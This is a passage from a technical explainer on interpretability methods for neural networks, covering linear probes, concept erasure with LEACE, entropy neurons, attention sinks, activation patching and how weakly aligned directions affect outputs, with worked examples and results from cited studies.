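where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the state. In the example, let $s$ have variance 1 and let $n$ be independent of it with variance $v$. Then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+v & v \\ v & v \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

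and $w \cdot h = s$ has variance 1, so the formula returns $(1, 0)$ however strong the noise is.

In language models, the two vectors usually point in quite different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the average states of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99. It also changed less than the weights when the probes were refitted on different subsets of the questions. Even the least similar patterns typically had a cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights.

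The distinction matters for behaviour as well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, constructed a series of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that cancels noise, like a filter, and a very large one gives $\Delta\mu$ itself. For each direction they measured how well it detected a concept, and how far adding it to the state changed the model's behaviour. They adjusted the size of each addition so that all of them disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally.

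In all three models, the best detectors ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for $\Delta\mu$. But adding the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as adding $\Delta\mu$ did. For steering sentiment, the best probe worked about as well as $\Delta\mu$, and an intermediate direction worked 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering.

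Readout alignment should therefore be calculated from the pattern or the class-mean difference, not from the probe's weights. However, the pattern also includes everything else that varies with the label in the data. If the true statements in a sample are also longer than the false ones, their average state differs partly because of length, and the pattern's alignment with the output may be due to length.

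### Has the probe memorised the answers?

High accuracy can also come from the probe's own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this effect. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word form one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

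| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe's extra 0.1 points are poor evidence of additional information in the state, because that probe can memorise almost anything. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

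A control task tests only for the shortcut it was designed to detect. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible probe for that task just memorises each word's tag. A real tagger has to use context, and this comparison doesn't test whether a probe does so.

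The control in *Causal Tongue-Tie* has a similar limit. Ding and Zhang gave each cause–effect pair a random label, and probes trained on those labels averaged 64% to 69%. But only 13 of the 31 pairs appeared in both the training and the test data. If the prompts are spread evenly over the pairs, a probe that memorised all 13 and guessed the rest would score about 71%. The control probes therefore scored close to the maximum possible from memorising, so the large selectivity reflects the small overlap as much as any inability to memorise. The control also can't detect a probe that relies on the question's format, because both orders of a pair share a label. Ding and Zhang describe it only as a check on shortcuts through particular pairs.

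Mean-difference directions need different controls because they have little capacity to memorise. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares them with random directions and with directions built from shuffled labels, and evaluates each score against the spread of its control scores.

Controls of this kind do not show that the network uses the information. A probe for the unused coordinate $n$ in the toy exclusive-or network would pass all of them.

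### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, uses particular properties to make its predictions. They removed each property from BERT's final hidden state and checked whether it still predicted the right words. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to detect it, projected the classifier's weight directions out of the state, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until the classifiers did little better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

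Some information that a probe could easily decode was unnecessary for predicting words. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy and their ends with 83%, against about 59% for guessing the most common class. But removing this information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2% for beginnings and 94.3% for ends. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

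The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT may therefore use this information slightly when it has to work out the word from context.

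Repeated projection can also remove much more information than intended. In one experiment, removing grammatical relations from BERT required deleting 738 of its 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random dimensions lowered it to 12%, so the drop shows little about grammar.

The two-dimensional example shows why. The next table gives the state after different attempts to remove $s$, assuming that $s$ averages zero.

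| Edit | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | $(s + n,\; n)$ |
| Project out the probe $(1, -1)$ | $(s/2 + n,\; s/2 + n)$ |
| Then project out a second probe, $(1, 1)$ | $(0,\; 0)$ |
| Project out only the pattern $(1, 0)$ | $(0,\; n)$ |
| Subtract the probe's reading along the pattern | $(n,\; n)$ |

Projecting out the probe leaves half the signal in the first coordinate and moves the other half into the second, which had none before. A second probe can still detect the signal, and projecting out that probe's direction removes both the remaining signal and the noise. Projecting out the pattern removes the signal in one step but also removes half the noise. The last edit, $h - (w \cdot h)\,a$, removes only the signal, by measuring it with the filter and subtracting that amount along the pattern.

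This last edit is the two-dimensional case of LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means coincide, the classifier can therefore do no better than one fixed prediction. Among all linear edits that make the means equal, LEACE changes the state least on average.

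*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment with better erasure methods. Mean projection removes one class-mean difference per class, so it and LEACE needed to remove only 12 to 45 directions, while repeated projection removed hundreds. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. The intact model's accuracy was 94.1%.

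| Property removed | Repeated projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated projection, the random control did more damage than the targeted removal in two of the three cases. With the other methods, removing the property always did more damage than the control, but the losses were far smaller than the original experiment suggested. For coarse parts of speech, the loss fell from 21 points to 4 with LEACE. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE. This supports the view that the missing property caused most of the loss.

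Removing an equal number of random directions is not a fair control for removing class-mean differences. A random direction in BERT accounts for 1/768 of the variance on average. Class-mean differences probably account for more, so removing them probably changes the state more. A stricter control would be to make random changes to the state of the same length as those caused by the removal, as Xu did when testing the unembedding directions that affect the logits least.

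Removing information about causal direction gave mixed results. Ding and Zhang identified the main direction along which paired commonsense questions differed near the end of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Projecting it out reduced the difference between the pairs' next-token predictions by 96%, while projecting out a random direction had almost no effect. But LEACE reduced the difference by only 22%, which suggests that most of the 96% came from other variation along that direction rather than the label. Moving the state along the direction changed Yes/No accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying the whole state from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but copying this late in the network may just carry over that question's answer. These tests don't establish that the decodable information helps determine the Yes/No answer.

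Linear erasure can also miss information that the network later uses. In the exclusive-or example, the inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ average $(0, 0)$ both when the answer is true and when it is false. LEACE would therefore leave the state unchanged, although the next layer computes the answer from it.

### One axis or fifteen dimensions

A probe may also find only part of what a computation needs. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained ten 256-unit recurrent networks on a well-known neuroscience task. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a context signal that selects one of the two, and has to report the direction of the selected evidence. The trained networks answered correctly about 87% of the time.

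Linear regression on the state at the end of the stimulus predicted the strength of both the motion evidence ($R^2 = 0.77$) and the colour evidence ($R^2 = 0.76$). The two regression axes were nearly orthogonal. But projecting either axis out of the state at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

The team then learned an invertible linear map that splits the state into a motion block, a colour block and a remainder. They trained the map so that a linear readout of the motion or colour block alone could make the corresponding decision. With 15 dimensions per block, setting the motion block to zero reduced accuracy on motion trials by about 39%, to roughly chance, and accuracy on colour trials by less than 4%. Setting the colour block to zero instead reduced accuracy mainly on colour trials. The separation grew with block size and levelled off at 15 to 20 dimensions.

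The map's flexibility doesn't explain this result. Saha and colleagues scored each split as the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones. Learned maps averaged 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets.

They conclude that the necessary computation is spread over more than one dimension. That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the type of removal and the number of dimensions removed. The team removed the regression axes, which are extraction filters, by orthogonal projection. If a filter has a cosine of 0.3 with its pattern, as in the language models above, this leaves 95% of the pattern's length. Zeroing a block of a non-orthogonal map instead measures with one set of vectors and subtracts along another, as LEACE does. The type of removal clearly mattered, because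 orthogonal splits produced almost no selective damage even with 50 dimensions per block. The number of dimensions also mattered, because the effect grew with block size when the type of removal stayed the same. Erasing motion with LEACE would help show how much each contributes to the difference.

For now, this method needs 15 to 20 dimensions, but the network's computation might need fewer. The result does show that an axis can predict a variable well even when removing that axis does almost no harm.

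### Drawing conclusions from a probe

By itself, high held-out accuracy shows only that a linear readout of the probed layer and position can predict the label for inputs like those in the test. The probe may be using the labeled property or something correlated with it. Its weights don't give the direction of the signal, and a failed probe doesn't rule out that the information is encoded nonlinearly.

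If controls test specifically for memorised labels and reliance on a particular wording, they can justify attributing a probe's success to the state instead of to those shortcuts. An analyst can then estimate the signal's direct effect by calculating the pattern and comparing it with the readout. Even high selectivity does not show whether later layers use the signal.

Supporting the claim that a network uses a property requires an intervention. If precisely removing the property harms behaviour more than an equally large change elsewhere in the state, and restoring it repairs the harm, the network probably relies on that property, or something closely tied to it, at that point in the computation. If removal has no effect, the network may have used the information earlier or may still have it in another form. Removal also can't show whether the signal is enough to change the answer. Testing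 that requires setting the activity in the relevant subspace to a chosen value and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

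## Testing whether a weakly aligned direction affects the output

Changing the activity along a direction orthogonal to every row of the unembedding has no direct effect on any logit if the normalisation scale stays fixed. The change can still affect the output by three indirect routes within one forward pass (a single run of the model from input to logits).

A later layer can read the direction and write its result along an aligned one, as in the toy exclusive-or network.

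The direction can also change which positions an attention head copies from. A head scores each position by the dot product of a query, computed from the current state, and a key, computed from the state at that position. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If a name-copying head gives "Mary" a score of 2 and "John" a score of 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a change along the unaligned direction swaps the scores, the head copies mostly "John", even though the change points towards neither name.

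Finally, activity along the direction adds to the length of the state, so the final normalisation shrinks every logit.

After the last layer, no other layer reads the state, so a direction exactly unaligned with the output can affect it only through normalisation. A weakly aligned direction also has a small direct effect.

### Confidence through normalisation: entropy neurons

The clearest example of the normalisation route is a group of neurons in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights and little direct effect on the prediction. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. To measure the direct effect, they calculated the cosine between each neuron's output weights and every unembedding row, then took the variance of these cosines over the vocabulary. A low variance means the neuron shifts all logits by similar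 amounts, which barely changes the probabilities.

In GPT-2 Small they found six such *entropy neurons*, which write almost entirely into the effective null space. To find out how these neurons act, they replaced each one's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this with the normalisation scale held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the loss changed much less when the scale was held fixed, so most of their effect passes through normalisation. Llama 2 7B has a similar group of neurons.

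The size of the effect follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the state has length $L$ and a neuron adds a vector of length $a$ at right angles to it, every logit shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (a/L)^2}}.$$

For $a = L/2$ the factor is 0.89, so a lead of 4 logits falls to 3.6. For $a = L/10$ the logits shrink by only 0.5%, which explains why these neurons need large weights. A neuron can also raise confidence by cancelling the state's existing activity along the neuron's direction.

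In GPT-2 the ranking of tokens can still change slightly, because the final LayerNorm rescales the state but not the fixed bias it adds afterward. The neurons changed the *entropy* of the prediction (how evenly the probability is spread over tokens) much more than they changed the top token.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons act through LayerNorm by comparing GPT-2 models with and without it. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither. A fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm still showed a smaller version of the original effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the difference.

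A component that writes into the null space may not affect confidence. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), some sparse-autoencoder features in this space shifted entropy far more than random features did, while others had almost no effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions largely share the same entropy neurons, with nearly the same weights, but this doesn't show that both versions use them in the same way.

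Stolfo and colleagues also found that when a text repeats an earlier passage, the neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue. This slightly increases the loss when the model is right and limits it when the model is confidently wrong. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) points out that induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated passages, appear to influence these neurons, so the neurons may help regulate copying.

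### Attention sinks in the weakly read band

Cancedda's study gives an example of the attention route. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when there is nothing useful to copy. Models often put the excess weight on the first token, a beginning-of-text marker called an *attention sink*. Copying from this token should disturb the prediction as little as possible.

In Llama 2 13B, this mechanism depends on the "dark" band, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the unembedding. One early feed-forward block writes a very long vector at the first token's position, almost entirely within this band. The vector attracts surplus attention from later heads and stays until the last few layers, which erase it and write an ordinary prediction there.

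Cancedda removed bands of directions from the residual stream after a chosen layer and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. When the removal came early in the network, the loss stayed high until the dark band was put back. To test whether this band carries information about the text at every position, Cancedda exchanged the filtered part of each state with the part at the same position in another prompt. The first token is the same in every prompt and has nothing before it, so the exchange left its state intact and changed all the others. The loss no longer dropped suddenly when the dark band was restored. The sudden drop returned when Cancedda removed the bands only at the first position.

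Together these tests are strong evidence that the first token's state accounts for most of the damage. They don't rule out smaller uses of the band elsewhere. An exchange also preserves anything that is the same across prompts at a given position.

Cancedda then kept the dark band and removed the five bands next to it, which together hold a quarter of all directions, after layer 12. The loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74, which means the model gave the correct tokens about 24% less probability on average (a geometric mean). Cancedda counts this loss as low, but the increase shows that these directions matter too.

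The evidence from generated text is weaker. Removing dark directions made the model repeat itself, and Cancedda suggests this happens because attention heads without a sink copy too much. But in the published example, removing the same number of random directions also produced repetitive text.

The dark band steers attention in the middle of the network, and in the final state, according to Xu's results, it directly helps separate the leading candidates.

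### Choosing an intervention

In both examples, the researchers hypothesized a specific route and blocked it. Without such a hypothesis, the choice of intervention can determine the result.

Setting a component to zero removes both its variation across inputs and any constant part that later layers depend on. Replacing it with its average removes only the variation. Swapping in its value from another input uses activity that the model produces, although the combination with the rest of the state may be unusual. A random rotation keeps the component's length but randomizes its direction.

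These edits also move the state by different distances. The next table gives the distance for a component of length $a$.

| Edit | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Halve it | $0.5a$ |
| Set it to zero | $a$ |
| Rotate it at random within many dimensions | about $1.4a$ |
| Reverse its sign | $2a$ |

Rotating a vector of length $a$ to a random direction moves it about $\sqrt2\,a$, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the original one. Halving the vector moves it $a/2$. For small changes, the divergence between the old and new predictions grows with the square of the distance, so a random rotation would cause about eight times as much divergence as halving, even in a network equally sensitive to every direction.

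As in the BERT experiments, a control that matches an edit's number of dimensions may not match the size of the change. Testing whether a direction is special requires a control that makes an equally large change. Experimenters who edit a whole subspace should also report its dimension.

The effect of a change also depends on its layer and token position. A change in an early layer has more layers after it in which to spread, fade or grow. A change at one token position leaves the others intact, and later attention heads can still read from those.

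### Scrambling and halving most of the state

Guda changed the four parts of the residual stream described earlier, one at a time, about an eighth of the way through the network, on 40 short-answer prompts in each of ten instruction-tuned models. The parts are P (the predicted token's direction), D and S (the next two groups of high-variance directions) and F (everything else). Guda scrambled F by shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, and rotated the other parts at random.

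The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average drop in the tokens' log-probabilities after the change, weighted by their original probabilities. If a model was nearly certain of its answer, a divergence of 2.8 nats means the answer's probability fell to about 6%, and 0.05 nats means it fell to about 95%.

| Part | Scrambled or rotated | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| F | 2.846 | 0.047 |
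| D | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| S | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| P | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Scrambling F had a large effect, averaging at least 1.0 nats in each of the ten models and exceeding 0.75 nats in each of four base models. This shows that the directions outside P, D and S collectively matter to the prediction, but not that any one of them matters much. F has over 99% of the dimensions, whereas D has about four on these prompts. In a 4,096-dimensional model, D's effect per dimension is roughly twenty times F's. This comparison is rough because effects don't simply add up across dimensions, but Guda also describes the effect of F as aggregate.

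Scrambling F destroys anything specific to the prompt, but it also destroys the constant background that later layers normally receive. Swapping F between prompts would largely preserve that background. Guda ran six "transplant" conditions as part of the same protocol, but does not report their results.

Guda uses the sixtyfold gap between scrambling and halving F to argue that direction matters more than magnitude. But scrambling moves F almost three times as far as halving does, and normalisation cancels most of the halving. If F holds 99% of the state's squared length, halving F and then normalising turns the state by only about 6°, while scrambling F turns it by about 89°. After the halving, later layers receive almost the same normalised input, so they add almost the same updates. If those updates make up most of the final state, halving F changes the final state little.

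The result for P is uninformative. In one dimension, a "random rotation" can only leave a number unchanged or reverse its sign. Reversing P moves it four times as far as halving it, and halving already had an effect of 0.001. The divergence of exactly zero therefore suggests that the rotation left P unchanged. Guda calls this test a null control. Even the effect of a real change to P at this depth would be weak evidence about its role in the final state, where the size of P directly sets the predicted token's logit.

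The smaller differences are also uncertain. The standard errors for rotating D and S are 0.032 and 0.020, so the data don't show that D matters more than S in this test.

Guda then let the models generate text after scrambling or halving F once, at a single position. This test used 84 more varied prompts and two depths.

| Change to F | Depth | Output identical | First token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
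| Scrambled | 12% | 6.1% | 64.8% |
| Halved | 12% | 38.8% | 12.4% |
| Scrambled | 70% | 9.6% | 83.3% |
| Halved | 70% | 47.4% | 28.5% |

Scrambling changed the output more often than halving in every model, but the two interventions are no better matched than before. Halving changed the first token more often at the greater depth, as we would expect if later updates dominate the halved state, since fewer of them remain at that depth.

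Most of the altered text was coherent. After early scrambling, 74% of outputs were minor rewordings of the original and 2.5% were failures such as repetition or gibberish. The other positions still held an intact record of the prompt, so these results don't show that a model can write coherently without F.

### Changes of equal length

A fair comparison between changing a state's direction and changing its magnitude must move the state the same distance in both cases. Vardhan and Teja (2026) did this with Pythia-410M in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*. At every token position in eight middle layers, they either rotated the state towards a random perpendicular direction or scaled it up or down. States in these layers typically have a length of 15 to 25.

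| Distance moved | Rise in loss from scaling | Rise in loss from rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

At a distance of 1, the rotation is only about 3°. It is towards random directions, each of which typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given token's row. Small changes in weakly aligned directions can therefore do considerable damage when they occur at every position and in several layers.

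Whether changing direction (rotation) has a larger effect than changing magnitude (scaling) depends on what the experimenter measures. At a distance of 5, scaling lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, and rotation lowered it by 1.6.

Vardhan and Teja also investigated how the damage spread. They saved the attention outputs from an undisturbed run and inserted them into the disturbed one, which undid 28.4% of the damage from rotation and 15.2% of the damage from scaling. Inserting the saved LayerNorm outputs instead undid 13.7% of the rotation damage and 29.9% of the scaling damage. The attention result reversed in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, so it doesn't hold for all such models.

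Guda cites this study as evidence that direction matters more than scale, but it only partly supports this. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small changes of scale did about five times as much damage as rotations of equal length. All the models Guda tested also use RMSNorm. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the reversal, but results from one model can't separate its effect from that of other differences.

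Steps of equal length in different directions can also differ greatly in their effect on the output, as Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in the original wording but incorrectly after a rewrite. For 72 such failures, they took the rewritten question's state at the last token after layer 54 of 64 and moved it halfway towards the corresponding state for the original question. They then compared the effect with that of equally long steps in random directions.

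| Step | Mean gain in the correct answer's margin (logits) | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the original state | 2.153 | 51.4% |
| Random direction | 0.013 | 2.8% |
| Random direction perpendicular to the correction | −0.005 | 1.6% |

The size of a change therefore doesn't determine its effect on the answer. Hu and colleagues also prove that, for any linear readout, two changes can have the same length and the same overlap with an earlier change, yet push the output in opposite directions.

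The step towards the original state may contain a large component aligned with the answer, so this experiment doesn't test weak alignment directly. An experimenter could isolate the weakly aligned part by removing the step's component along the answer difference, then rescaling the controls to match. The near-zero effect of random steps is consistent with the damage in Pythia because the two experiments differed. Hu and colleagues changed one position late in the network and averaged increases and decreases in the margin, while Vardhan and Teja disturbed every position in eight layers and measured the loss.

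### When a patch activates a dormant route

An analyst who searches for the direction with the greatest effect may find one that the model does not normally use to carry the relevant information, and random controls can't detect this error. To patch a direction, the analyst replaces the activity along it with the activity from another input and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the output then changes as if the model had received the other input, the direction appears to carry the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can succeed even when the model does not normally use the direction for this purpose.

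Suppose a component has the state $(x, 0)$, where $x$ is 1 or −1, and outputs twice its second coordinate. The first coordinate is *disconnected* because no later step uses it. The second is *dormant* because it could affect the output but is always zero. A separate path carries $x$ to the output, so the full output is $x$.

Suppose activity from an input with $x = 1$ is patched into an input with $x = -1$ along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The projection onto $v$ changes from $-1/\sqrt2$ to $1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1, 1)$.

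| What is patched | Component's state | Component's output | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 | −1 |
| First coordinate | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | −1 |
| Second coordinate | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 | −1 |
| Whole component | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | −1 |
| Diagonal | $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch flips the answer. Variation in the disconnected coordinate causes this patch to move the dormant coordinate to a value that never occurs naturally.

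Large activity makes this easier. If the first coordinate were $10x$, a patch along a direction whose cosine with the second coordinate is only 0.1 would still move that coordinate by about 2, twice as far as in the table. A weakly aligned direction can therefore pass a patching test because of a small aligned part that the model does not use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that the model should complete with "Mary" instead of "John". Certain attention heads use the positions of the names to decide which one to copy. The researchers used gradient descent to find a direction that could switch this position signal, first in the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer and then in the residual stream. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity are disconnected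 from its output.

The table gives the average reduction in the correct name's lead. A value above 100% means that the patch reversed the lead on average.

| Patch | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the feed-forward layer, one direction appeared to control nearly half the lead, although patching the whole layer slightly helped the correct answer. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part. In the residual stream, the connected part alone worked almost as well as the full direction, and patching the whole state also reversed the answer. They therefore consider the residual-stream direction a faithful description of how the model transmits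 the position.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The test could then reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the observed cases to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions.

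The objection has some merit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a toy network with all the coordinates in one layer, the distinction depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes gives an equally valid description in which the "illusory" direction carries the signal and the original path splits into a disconnected part and a dormant part. In a real transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix activity from different components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

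A successful patch in the feed-forward layer doesn't show that the layer normally transmits the signal, because patching the whole layer had no such effect. An analyst can detect this problem by patching the whole component and the connected part separately, and by checking whether the patched activity stays within its natural range. The connected part is harder to define in the middle of the residual stream, because a later layer may read almost any direction there.

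### When later layers hide an effect

An intervention that barely changes the output can also mislead, because the direction may still be important. Later components may compensate for the change, as they did for the damaged name-copying heads in Pythia. Makelov and colleagues likewise warn that backup components can become active when an experimenter alters the component that normally performs the task.

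Guda suggests that this kind of repair explains why rotating D once has so little effect. The rotation turned D by about 102° on average at the layer where Guda applied it, but by the penultimate layer of the seven dense models, D was 0.19° to 1.72° from its original direction. The recovery was slightly weaker in the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. In the largest of those three, the remaining angle reached 30° on the more varied prompts.

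A smaller angle doesn't prove that later layers removed the disturbance. Suppose D starts as $(1, 0)$ and the intervention turns it into $(0, 1)$. If later layers add $(50, 0)$ in both runs, the final vectors are $(51, 0)$ and $(50, 1)$, which are only about 1° apart. The difference between the runs is still $(-1, 1)$, but it is now small relative to the vectors themselves.

In Mistral 7B, the angle was 0.59° at the penultimate layer but 39.48° at the final one, which suggests that dilution is at least part of the explanation. Guda excludes the final layer, arguing that the projection to the vocabulary inflates all disturbances there, but there would have been little left to inflate if earlier layers had removed the disturbance completely. Measuring the length of the difference between the two runs at each layer would help distinguish repair from dilution. Repair should shrink the difference,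 whereas under dilution it should stay about the same length while the rest of the state grows.

Later layers can also amplify a disturbance. When Vardhan and Teja applied rotations of length 5 in Pythia's middle layers, the difference from the undisturbed run grew to 123.8 by the final layer, compared with 38.9 for scaling. Some of that growth came from repeating the rotation in eight layers, but the difference more than tripled after the last rotation.

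An experimenter can find effects that later components mask by comparing the direct effect with the total effect. If the direct effect is larger, later components counteracted the change. This comparison can miss an effect that depends on indirect routes, because the direct effect excludes them. Intervening at several depths, or at every position that holds the same information, includes those routes and gives later components fewer opportunities to counteract the change.

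Position mattered even in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Replacing the entire last-token state at layer 54 with the state from the original question corrected 80.7% of 187 failures. The rest remained wrong, and the other positions still held activity from the rewritten question that the remaining layers could use.

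## Testing when a weakly aligned direction takes effect

When a network feeds its state back into itself, activity that leaves the current output unchanged may still change a later one. An intervention can therefore seem to have no effect if the experimenter stops measuring too early. Readout alignment measures only the immediate effect.

### A push that acts later

Take a recurrent network with a two-dimensional state $x_t$ and no nonlinearity. At each step it updates its state and computes an output:

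$$x_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} x_t, \qquad y_t = (1, 0)\cdot x_t.$$

The second coordinate has a readout alignment of zero, but each update adds twice the second coordinate's value to the first coordinate. The table shows how much the output changes after a push of length one along each coordinate.

| Steps after the push | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum of squares over all steps |
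|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push along (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 1.33 |
| Push along (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 11.85 |

By the sum of squares, the direction orthogonal to the readout has almost nine times as much influence as the readout direction itself.

We can calculate this sum for any direction without simulating each push. Call the update matrix $A$ and the readout $c$. After $t$ steps, a push $v$ has become $A^t v$ and changes the output by $c \cdot A^t v$. Squaring and adding gives

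$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (c \cdot A^t v)^2 = v^{T} G\, v, \qquad G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (A^{T})^t\, c\, c^{T} A^t.$$

Control theorists call $G$ the *observability Gramian*. The sum is finite if every push eventually dies out. For a network with several outputs, $C^T C$ replaces $c\,c^T$, where the rows of $C$ are the readout vectors.

The eigenvectors of $G$ rank directions by their total effect on present and future outputs. In the example,

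$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.33 & 1.78 \\ 1.78 & 11.85 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The most influential direction, $(0.16, 0.99)$, has a total of 12.14 but a cosine of only 0.16 with the readout. The least influential, $(0.99, -0.16)$, has a total of 1.04 and a cosine of 0.99. Ranking these two directions by readout alignment would put them in the wrong order of influence.

We need the whole row of the table to see when the effect occurs, because the total, a sum of squares, can be the same for a brief immediate effect and a delayed one. In a nonlinear network, the row also depends on the size of the push and the network's state at the time, so an experimenter has to measure the row under several conditions.

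### Layers and tokens

A recurrent network has one clock, but a transformer has two. The state at one token position passes up through the layers, and attention heads also carry information from it to later positions. Before its final linear map, a head at position $i$ outputs

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the state at position $j$, $W_V$ determines what the head copies, and the $a_{ij}$ are its attention weights. A push at position $j$ can therefore change both what later heads copy and how much they copy from there. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the influence of one position on a later one as a sum over all the chains of positions that connect them.

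The delay need not follow a smooth curve like the one in the table, because it can depend on when a later query matches the key at the pushed position. Suppose a push at position 5 changes no logit there, but a later head copies it forward as a vector along the unembedding row for "Mary". If the head attends to position 5 with a weight of 0.01 from positions 6 to 9 and 0.8 from position 10, the push has eighty times as much effect at position 10 as at each of positions 6 to 9.

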